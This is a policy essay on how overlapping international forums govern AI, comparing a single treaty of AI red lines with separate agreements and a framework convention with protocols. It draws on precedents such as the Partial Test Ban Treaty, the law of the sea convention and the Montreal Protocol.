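The term "regime complex" comes from *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004), which traces how governments changed the rules on owning seeds and plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take a sample of a plant and breed from it. When biotechnology made genes valuable, companies wanted patents on improved varieties, and developing countries with many wild plants wanted to own the raw material. Governments never settled these claims in one negotiation and instead wrote rules in at least five places: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of crop gene banks, the trade agreement on intellectual property known as TRIPS, and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

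The rules clashed because the gene banks gave samples to anyone, while the 1992 biodiversity convention treated plants as the property of the country they came from. Ignoring the convention infuriated developing countries. Separating the samples collected before 1992 from later ones proved expensive and complicated, because a modern crop may descend from dozens of strains. After about a decade, governments agreed on a new FAO treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Companies that sell products based on the pool must pay into a fund.

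Raustiala and Victor found that contradictions usually arose at the boundary between two institutions and seldom lasted within one. They also found that broad negotiations with a public deadline produced agreements even when governments disagreed, but in wording vague enough to hide the disagreement. Specialised forums agreed quickly when governments' interests matched and were otherwise inactive. The AI summits have likewise produced vague texts on schedule, while the biological weapons working group has spent four years on a more precise one.

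In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) applied the idea of a regime complex to global warming. In an earlier version of the paper, Victor and Keohane (2010) predicted that attempts at a comprehensive climate regime would probably fail and that narrower institutions were more promising. The 2015 Paris Agreement only partly contradicts this prediction, because nearly every country joined but each sets its own target.

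Keohane and Victor did not think a loose arrangement was always better, and they set six standards for one: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (rules clear enough to follow), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (agreement with scientific knowledge). The existing rules on AI help with weapons do badly on determinacy because governments have not agreed what counts as help.

### Moving a dispute to another forum

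Governments can exploit overlap between forums in several ways. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) reserves the term "forum shopping" for seeking a favourable decision on a particular problem. For example, some governments invited the election monitors they expected to be most lenient. Regime shifting aims to change the rules themselves. A coalition takes a subject to another institution, obtains rules it prefers there, and uses them to put pressure on the original institution. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) borrows the term "regime shifting" from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer and adds competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied governments found a new body. Germany and others founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the existing energy agency neglected wind and solar power.

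The history of patents shows how regime shifting works. In the 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries. The obvious forum was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), but each member there had one vote, and developing countries wanted weaker standards. Rich governments therefore moved the subject to the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where they could offer access to their markets in return. Developing countries wrongly expected to discuss mainly counterfeit goods there. In 1994 they had to accept TRIPS, an intellectual property agreement with minimum standards and enforceable rulings, or lose the tariff cuts negotiated in the same talks.

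Developing countries then used the same method. They encouraged the World Health Organization, the FAO and human rights bodies to say that patents must be balanced against other goals, and cited those statements in the WTO. In 2001 the WTO's ministers declared that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health. According to Alter and Meunier, developing countries never fundamentally relaxed TRIPS, but they secured more flexibility than American and European companies may have wanted.

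Morse and Keohane argue that a coalition needs a credible alternative before it can challenge an institution in this way. Rich countries could use access to their markets, and developing countries could use their votes in other UN bodies. On AI, most governments have only their votes. The EU is the clearest exception, because the leading developers want to sell there.

### Does overlap favour powerful states?

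In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, the political scientist Daniel Drezner described how letting states choose among organisations could push each organisation to perform better to keep its members, and could let like-minded states cooperate even if others stay out. He was more doubtful in *The power and peril of international regime complexity* (2009), warning that overlap can make institutions matter less, partly because legal and technical expertise is unevenly distributed and a state's reputation is divided among many forums.

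Expertise is the easiest of these to see in AI. The United States can send specialists to every meeting on AI, while a small country may have three diplomats in Geneva to cover every issue. The role of reputation is less clear. A government that breaks a promise in one forum may hope that nobody cares in another. But Alter and Meunier report a suggestion by Christina Davis, a contributor to their collection, that overlap makes breaking a promise more damaging because it reduces trust in other forums too. Drezner concluded that the effects on powerful states remained open to debate.

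Case studies support both sides. Judith Kelley, who studied election monitoring for the same collection, found that competing organisations crowded into capital cities, where the press was, and that governments quoted whichever report suited them. But she also thought that fewer governments might have admitted monitors if the UN had been the main provider.

When forums overlap, one can also correct another that has no superior. After 2001 the Security Council froze the assets of people it linked to Al-Qaida without giving them a hearing. Sweden and others objected with little effect. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that carried out the freeze, in a case brought by a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the sanctions list, and in 2011 strengthened the ombudsperson's powers.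 Morse and Keohane count 26 people removed through this process by 2013. The court succeeded because it could stop 27 governments from applying the sanctions, and no court has comparable power over an international decision on AI.

Another argument for having several forums is that one may succeed if others fail. Suppose three forums each have a 0.2 chance of adopting a rule. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. But if one government's refusal would decide the outcome in all three, the chance is still 0.2. Limits on frontier developers come close to this case because the United States can refuse in every forum. Extra forums are more useful when they face different obstacles. For instance, Russia can block a new entry on Wassenaar's control lists, but it has no vote in the Australia Group.

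### One body for AI, or many?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared a single umbrella body with a patchwork of institutions. They argued that a central body would have more political weight and would spare governments and campaigners from following many processes. But it would be slow to create and hard to change, and strict rules tend to keep states from joining. Forum shopping and coordination could favour either approach, depending on the design. A patchwork sometimes organises itself, and moving to a new forum can be a way to avoid a bad one.

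They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate forums were beginning to coordinate on their own. Their paper predates the AI summits, the UN's scientific panel and most of the incidents that now worry governments, so the comparison needed newer evidence.

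*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described AI governance as a regime complex. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe, and only weak differences in what the institutions do. If these institutions were organising themselves, they should be dividing the work, so the weak differences are a bad sign. The count is limited evidence, though, because it includes many institutions of very unequal importance.

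China is sponsoring a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. The paper *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* interprets it using the idea of competitive regime creation. By Morse and Keohane's definition, a new body counts as a challenge only if its rules or practices conflict with existing ones or significantly modify them. China also says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, so whether the organisation counts as a challenge depends on what it does. The Indian Express columnist reports that many developing countries find China's offer attractive, and warns that a regime without Beijing would become a Western club and lead to a parallel Chinese bloc of standards.

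*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the regime complex idea fits only commercial AI, where standards bodies and national laws overlap. It says the contest over the most strategically important systems is between American chip controls and Chinese efforts at self-sufficiency, and that better institutions cannot resolve it. This describes chip policy well but is too strong as a general claim, because nuclear rivals have built overlapping institutions for decades, and Washington and Beijing now have a channel for reporting AI incidents.

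### What governments back and what they block

The same governments have supported AI rules in one forum and resisted them in another.

| Government | Has backed | Has resisted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Dialogue and incident channel with China; voluntary accord with companies | Central control of AI through the UN; General Assembly resolutions on military AI |
| China | UN-centred governance; its own proposed organisation; dialogue with the United States | The statement by Finland and Norway, which it did not sign |
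| Russia | A binding UN treaty on cyberspace | Binding rules on autonomous weapons |
| United Kingdom | A global AI agreement through the G20 | A binding treaty on autonomous weapons |

Russia can support some binding rules and oppose others without contradicting itself. It wants a cyber treaty based on national sovereignty, which would suit its policies, and it objects to limits on weapons it is using.

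The most important case is the United States, which voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation said the newer text risked starting down the "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The administration had changed between the two votes but the available forums hardly had, so forum shopping does not explain why Washington turned against the UN.

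In September 2026, Michael Kratsios rejected a global regulator at the Security Council, and the United States announced its dialogue with China the same week. The two positions are consistent, though the Indian Express columnist calls them paradoxical, because in a bilateral dialogue no third country votes and no international official checks the result. The White House accord with six companies, signed the following week, has the same attraction. The dialogue and the accord let Washington say that it is dealing with the danger, which makes it politically easier to reject a UN body.

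China uses the same kinds of venue, including a domestic industry alliance through which its companies made voluntary safety commitments. It also gains from supporting the UN in public. As long as American opposition blocks a UN regulator, Beijing does not have to decide whether to let one inspect its companies.

Bilateral talks may still be the right place to start for the most capable systems, since nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. But they could also weaken wider negotiations. Davis found that regional trade agreements reduced support for the WTO's talks because they settled the easier issues elsewhere and fewer participants had a direct stake in the rest. If Washington and Beijing settled their own concerns about incidents and testing, they would have less reason to bargain with other countries over access to AI and its benefits.

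### How two definitions would open a loophole

Suppose the G20 and a later agreement between the United States and China both ban self-replicating AI. G20 ministers, who worry about escapes, forbid any system from copying itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. The United States and China use the test that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing and forbid any system from copying itself without human approval.

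| What the AI agent does | G20 wording | US-China wording |
|---|---|---|
| Starts extra copies in its developer's own data centre, without approval | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Copies itself to customers' machines abroad, under a blanket approval | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Escapes to a stranger's server, without approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If both rules bind a government, the overlap makes the law stricter, because its companies may not make unapproved copies at home or any copies abroad. The loophole opens only if the government may choose which rule to follow. Its companies could then cite the G20 wording to justify unapproved copies at home and the bilateral wording to justify approved copies abroad. Only unapproved copies abroad would still be forbidden, and no company plans to allow those anyway.

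A government could get this choice in several ways. If neither text is legally binding, it can quote the definition it prefers. The United States and China could insist that their own agreement takes precedence for them. Negotiators often prevent legal conflicts with a "savings clause", which says that a new agreement does not affect an older one. Governments bargained hard over one in the Biosafety Protocol, which covers trade in genetically modified products, because the protocol overlaps with WTO rules. A clause that gave the bilateral agreement priority would remove the legal conflict by making the weaker rule apply.

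Governments can also create conflicting texts on purpose. Raustiala and Victor describe "strategic inconsistency", in which governments write a rule that contradicts another forum's rule so that others have to renegotiate. More often, texts conflict because negotiators in different ministries and on different timetables fail to coordinate. Alter and Meunier expect lawyers to clear up such differences when governments want the same thing. When governments disagree, some will block the clarification so they can keep choosing which rule to follow. A country whose companies sell agents that install themselves on customers' machines would have a commercial reason to block it.

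### What could hold the forums together

In *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Abbott (2013) proposed that leading organisations build stronger links, coordinate more, support weaker institutions and encourage new ones where there are gaps. For AI, the clearest gap is in replication and shutdown, which no treaty body covers. Four kinds of link could reduce conflicts among existing forums.

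**Shared definitions** would close the loophole in the example. If both texts forbade copying that is either unapproved or outside the developer's control, the choice of forum would no longer matter. But definitions contain policy decisions, which makes them hard to agree on, and the shared thresholds promised in Seoul never appeared. Governments might do better to start with one narrow term, such as replication, than with a vocabulary for all of AI.

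**A common scientific panel** could give every forum the same facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for climate policy, and the UN's AI panel could do the same for AI risks. For example, it could describe how to test whether a model can copy itself past realistic defences. American and Chinese officials could use that description in private without endorsing the panel. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, which makes open use less likely for now. A panel cannot decide how much risk is acceptable, and it depends on companies for much of its evidence.

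**Cross-references** put one body's text into another's rules. TRIPS requires WTO members to comply with most of the Paris Convention on patents, which WIPO administers. Under the WTO's food safety agreement, a national rule that conforms to the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards, is presumed lawful. This method saves negotiators from writing a second definition, but whether states accept it can depend on whose text is borrowed. China would probably not object if the Australia Group used wording from the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, because China is a party. It would object if the Convention's parties were asked to adopt the Australia Group's wording, because the Group's supplier countries would then be writing a rule for countries they excluded.

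**A coordinating secretariat** could watch for conflicts between forums. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on hazardous waste and chemicals have shared an executive secretary since 2011, although each keeps its own members and rules. All three are open treaties with similar procedures, whereas a secretariat for AI would also have to deal with export-control groups, company pledges and private talks between two governments, none of which would have to include it. The United States, which rejects a central regulator, would probably see the secretariat as a first step toward one.

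A less ambitious version would not need anyone's permission. The OECD, which already keeps a public database of national AI policies, or a university could publish each forum's definition of each proposed red line and flag cases that one forum forbids and another allows. Governments could ignore the list, but negotiators would know about a conflict before they signed, and a government that relied on the weaker definition would find it harder to claim it was unaware of the conflict.

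## One treaty for all red lines, or separate agreements?

There are several good reasons to negotiate the red lines as a package. For example, a single treaty would prevent companies from exploiting differences between two agreements' definitions of self-replication. The main reason against it is that a state that cannot accept one part may reject the whole treaty. Four past negotiations suggest a compromise: a general treaty with a separate protocol for each prohibition. This would work only if the first protocol restricted something that companies or governments actually do.

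### What a package can achieve

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. A LessWrong post, *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, argues that nobody knows yet what China or the United States would refuse, because either might accept a term it dislikes in return for concessions elsewhere in the treaty.

Suppose two AI powers, A and B, are discussing inspections of data centres, sales of A's chips to B, and a ban on autonomous weapons. The invented numbers below show what each state gains or loses compared with having no agreement.

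| Subject of the deal | State A | State B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | +3 | −1 | B refuses |
| Chip sales | −1 | +3 | A refuses |
| Inspections and chip sales | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Weapons ban | −5 | +1 | A refuses |
| All three subjects | −3 | +3 | A refuses |

Inspections and chip sales would each fail as a separate agreement, but they succeed as a package because each state gains more than it loses. Adding the weapons ban makes A's total negative, so A vetoes the whole package, including the bargain it wanted. B could not get A to accept by paying it, because B would have to offer more than 3, which is all that B gains. The negotiators would do better to drop the weapons ban and keep the joint gain of 4.

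The most realistic trade between Washington and Beijing is probably looser American chip controls in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centres. China objects to the controls and is unlikely to open its data centres without getting something in return. But the United States treats the controls as a matter of security, so its loss from relaxing them may be much larger than 1.

Linkage can also help with enforcement where retaliation in kind makes no sense, because parties to a package could cut off the offender's supply of chips. A similar penalty could work without a treaty. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing and independent audits. But linked penalties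 also spread disputes, so a quarrel over surveillance could end with one side suspending inspections of data centres.

Shared verification is a good reason to combine some red lines. Rules on weapons uplift, cyberattack, self-replication and loss of shutdown all require testing models before release, so one team with one set of access rights could check all four. Chip records could help verify limits on both superintelligence and automated research. But a model tester could not tell whether an army lets software choose targets or whether a police force uses AI to follow protesters. Prohibitions on how governments use AI would therefore gain very little from sharing an inspectorate with prohibitions on what companies build.

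A single treaty would also leave fewer gaps. The Global Call for AI Red Lines argues that a binding agreement would stop companies from moving to countries with looser rules. But it would do this only among the countries that join, and a demanding package may attract fewer of them. The resulting gaps in country coverage could be larger than the gaps between definitions that a single treaty would close.

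Finally, leaders rarely give a technical subject much attention, and a single negotiation would apply what attention they do give to the hard prohibitions as well as the easy ones. If each of seven red lines had its own conference, the same ministers would be needed at all of them, and they would probably send junior officials to the least glamorous.

### What separate agreements can achieve

Separate agreements can produce results early. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, writes that comprehensive regulation could take years even if governments eventually agreed. He suggests that emergency measures, such as the channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September, may be the most governments can agree on for now.

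Each agreement can also draw on experts in its subject, and the politics differ between subjects. In her interview with Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discussed military AI separately from the rest of AI governance because governments bargain over it differently.

The strongest advantage of separate agreements is that a failure in one negotiation need not stall the others. Russia's quarrel over observers held up the autonomous weapons conference in November, but the cyber mechanism still scheduled its December meetings. In a single negotiation, the same quarrel could have held up every red line.

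A single treaty covering several prohibitions could be much less likely to win agreement than any one of them alone. If there are seven prohibitions, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being acceptable to every state whose consent is necessary, the chance that all seven are acceptable is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. Separate negotiations would produce 5.6 agreements on average. Linking the prohibitions could increase the package's chances by compensating states that lose from particular prohibitions, but it would have to raise each prohibition's chance to about 0.97 for the package to reach 0.8.

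The same problem arises in domestic ratification. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the voting members of the US Senate, so 34 senators can always defeat one. If a treaty covered seven subjects, an objection to any one of them could lead a senator to vote against the whole treaty.

Separate agreements have two risks of their own. Governments would start with the easy prohibitions, and public pressure might fade before they reached the hard ones. They would also have less to trade, because a state that has already obtained the rule it wanted has little reason to make concessions on the next.

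The other risk is that governments will present symbolic bans, most obviously the pledge on nuclear launch decisions, as progress. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, warned ahead of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva of an event "widely attended, diplomatically discussed and generally ignored in substance". One sign that a ban is symbolic is that nobody would have to change their plans when it took effect. Such a ban may still be useful as insurance, but it should not be a reason to delay other bans.

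### Four precedents

Almost every government opposed cloning human babies when France and Germany asked the General Assembly in 2001 to prepare a treaty against it, but they disagreed about what else the treaty should cover. The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to permit that research, or at least let each country decide, and proposed banning the cloning of babies first.

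In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of human cloning for two years, and the full Assembly later cut the delay to one. A year later neither side had enough support for its treaty, and they settled for a declaration. The Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, asking members to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Britain, China and Belgium voted against it and continued to permit research.

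The Global Call is generous in listing this declaration among its successes for establishing a norm. The declaration was not binding, and there is still no worldwide treaty against cloning a baby, although nearly everyone wanted one. Supporters of the wider ban refused to accept a treaty covering only the part on which everyone agreed. A treaty on self-replicating AI could fail in the same way if some governments insisted that it also cover every use of AI in AI research.

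The negotiators of the Partial Test Ban Treaty settled the part they could agree on and left out the rest. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending all nuclear tests in October 1958. By early 1963 they were stuck on underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. That July the three countries left underground tests out and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect in October.

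Fallout dropped sharply, which benefited everyone. But the United States and the Soviet Union conducted more than 1,000 underground tests after 1963. Much of the public campaign against testing had been about radioactive material in milk and children's teeth, and the campaign weakened once fallout declined. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never taken effect because several states that must ratify it have not.

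The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best historical evidence that an easy agreement can reduce pressure for a hard one. It is weaker evidence that the negotiators should have refused the easy one. They had tried for nearly five years to ban all nuclear tests and were no closer to agreeing on inspections than when they started. Without the partial ban, the likely result in 1963 was no treaty and more fallout.

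Governments have also tried the reverse. In 1958 a UN conference on the law of the sea produced four separate conventions. Countries joined the ones they liked, and they could not agree on how far from the coast a state's waters extend. When a new conference opened in 1973, its members decided to negotiate a single text that each state would have to accept or reject as a whole.

The bargain worked much like the one between A and B. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, coastal states wanted wider territorial waters and control of fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles out, and developing countries wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed. The conference adopted the text in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

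The Reagan administration voted against the whole UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it objected to the rules on seabed mining, and most other industrial countries put off ratifying the treaty. It took effect only in November 1994, after negotiators had rewritten the mining rules in a separate agreement that July. The United States still has not joined.

The package nonetheless settled questions that the separate conventions had left open, and even the United States accepts most of the rest as customary law. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that all states, including non-parties, must respect ships' right of passage through straits, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. But the treaty entered into force 21 years after the conference opened, and AI developers could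 release dozens of generations of models in that time. The absence of the United States would also damage an AI treaty far more, since most of the leading developers are there.

The ozone treaties followed a middle course, partly by accident. Governments meeting in Vienna in March 1985 had hoped to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main gases destroying the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in aerosol cans, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. Each side's proposal largely matched what it was already doing at home. The governments could not agree, so they adopted a general convention that required them to cooperate and do research, and asked for a protocol on CFCs by 1987 if possible.

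Two months later, scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. Negotiations were already under way with a set deadline, and they produced the Montreal Protocol on schedule. Its parties first agreed to cut the main CFCs by about half before the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could move quickly because a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed in the protocol, and the change binds every party without a new round of ratifications. An AI treaty will need a similar procedure, since any threshold for classifying a model as dangerous is likely to be out of date within a year or two.

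It also helped Montreal that a small number of companies made CFCs and that the largest of them could see a market in substitutes. Governments used the same design for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The United States ratified the convention but not the protocol. A framework can keep a subject ready for when governments want to act, but it does little to persuade them to act.

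### What current proposals would combine

The proposals that look most like a comprehensive AI treaty mostly cover fewer red lines than they seem to. The Global Call is the exception, because its examples of what a single treaty could cover range from nuclear command to children's safety. National governments would license advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that companies' systems comply.

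The campaign also describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, but its examples include autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty on those. The campaign will have to either leave autonomous weapons off its list or proceed without those two powers.

Other drafts are much narrower in subject. One is the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a 2023 proposal included in a survey of such plans, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from TAISC and from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development by capping the computation that developers may use. All fifteen articles of the draft on superintelligence in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) serve one ban.

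These drafts sensibly combine definitions, limits, inspections and penalties. But they would not restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons, so they are separate agreements rather than one treaty for all red lines. Some of their supporters expect even these provisions to be divided. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a single text for illustration, but its drafters expect governments to deal with different aspects separately in practice.

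In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to technology leaders' warnings by calling for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. Urgency favours small agreements, which governments can usually finish soonest. It is also a reason to prepare texts before a crisis, and these could include a package.

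Layered designs divide the work by function. The columnist in The Indian Express would combine five elements:

- binding national law in the countries where the leading developers work
- international capability thresholds that trigger tests before release
- mandatory reporting of incidents across borders
- a scientific body to establish shared facts
- inspections based on monitoring computing power, for the most capable systems only

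This design suits the technology because one threshold or one incident report could serve several red lines. However, it has no list of prohibitions, so when a government learns from a test that a model is dangerous, somebody still has to decide whether the developer must stop.

*Global Minds, Local Governance*, a law review essay, similarly recommends international cooperation on core questions and flexibility for countries on the rest. In *Regulating AI Across Borders*, Ullah and Sohail (2025) stay closer to a single treaty, proposing one binding text with different levels of obligation, an annex for each sector and a global observatory. Annexes are normally part of a treaty, so a state that joins accepts them, but it can decline a protocol, which is a separate agreement. This difference matters most for the red lines that a great power opposes.

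### A framework with protocols

Singapore has proposed the middle course at the UN. On 26 September 2026, Balakrishnan asked the General Assembly to explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". According to The Straits Times, he thought it was too late to call for a halt to development but wanted clear limits on what autonomous systems can do. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common legal framework at the same session. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, had already proposed one treaty for sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and deciding how to govern it.

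The fullest legal analysis is by Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. A framework convention, as they describe it, usually has three kinds of clause:

- objectives for the convention and everything that follows from it
- broad duties, such as taking measures or developing policies, which bind the parties even while they remain vague
- permanent institutions, normally a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat

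Protocols then fill in the details, and in most cases only parties to the convention may join them. A state could therefore join the convention and refuse the protocol on autonomous weapons, but it could not join the protocol on nuclear launch decisions without joining the convention. The researchers cite legal scholar Timothy Meyer's argument that this structure stops governments from choosing new partners for every issue, and so assures other states of a seat at later negotiations. Countries without frontier developers would value that assurance because they are the most likely to be left out.

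The design keeps some of the advantages of a package. Every protocol could use the same definitions, scientific advice and secretariat, and negotiators could still link two protocols if each contained something the other side wanted. If one protocol failed, the others would not be formally affected. This solves most of the problem that ruined the cloning treaty, because negotiators could have left research cloning to a later protocol.

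A convention with separate protocols doesn't remove vetoes. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has this structure, and a single state can still block a new protocol. An AI convention would need a rule that lets a large majority adopt a protocol for the states that want it. The United States might then stay out of the convention to avoid being outvoted, even though a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

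The other danger is that a framework convention will be too vague. Villalobos and Maas note that many such conventions have been ineffective, and the one existing treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, illustrates why. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), it opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation and involved trade-offs to reach consensus. Villalobos and Maas find that it mostly repeats duties states already had. Its exceptions for private actors, national security, defence and work done before a system's deployment together cover nearly every red line that campaigners want.

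They therefore recommend a hybrid, in which the convention would contain specific duties where governments already converge and protocols would deal with the rest. Their example is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for shipping waste and left liability for accidents to a later protocol. But rules left to a later protocol may never take effect. Governments adopted the Basel liability protocol in 1999, and two decades later it still had too few ratifications to enter into force.

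For AI, the duty to report serious incidents is the best candidate for the convention itself. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for this, Finland and Norway call for it in their statement, and the British government includes it among its proposed guardrails. States could accept it without agreeing on which abilities are too dangerous. A promise to join a scientific assessment would also be useful, but Washington would probably want a body other than the UN's panel to do it.

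### Which protocol should come first?

A ban on AI control of nuclear launch decisions would be the easiest to adopt, but it would make a poor first protocol. The nine nuclear-armed governments could adopt it without a convention, it would need no testers or inspectors that later protocols could use, and it would let all other governments claim progress without changing anything. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be harder to adopt, because armies are buying them and governments in Geneva have until 2028 to finish their text. A limit on superintelligence would need the most trust between Washington and Beijing, which have barely begun to exchange testing methods.

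AI help with biological weapons is a better place to start. The United States and China already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and neither gains anything if a terrorist learns to make such a weapon. The leading American developers already test for this danger, so the extra cost to them would be modest. One country with weak safeguards could endanger all the others, so broad membership would be useful from the beginning, and a universal convention could provide it.

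Such a protocol could require developers to test a model before releasing it or publishing its weights, and forbid release if the model gave beginners more than an agreed amount of help. Developers who publish weights would have to test on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. The parties could raise or lower the threshold by a two-thirds vote, as under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol could use the Biological Weapons Convention's definition of a weapon to avoid another overlap between forums.

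The main objection would come from China, whose companies would have to withhold some of their open models. The United States has an interest in open models too, and some researchers would reasonably complain that the rule kept useful tools from them. Beijing might want easier access to chips in return for agreeing. If Washington refused, the two governments could start with a duty to run the tests and exchange results, and add the ban on release later. That would be much weaker, but companies that now test little or nothing would still have to find out what their models can do.

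This protocol would also prepare for the next one. Laboratories that already had legal access to models before release, and had learned to test them for biological help, could also test whether those models copy themselves or resist shutdown. Many of the officials would already know one another. A protocol on replication is harder to write because there is no agreed test for it, and a year or two of shared testing would help.

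Starting with biology could still weaken pressure for agreements on the other red lines, as the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests weakened pressure to ban the rest. The Vienna negotiators reduced that risk by setting a year for the protocol they had failed to write. Governments that adopt a framework on AI could likewise set a year for a protocol on replication, and agree to meet then even if the talks have gone badly.
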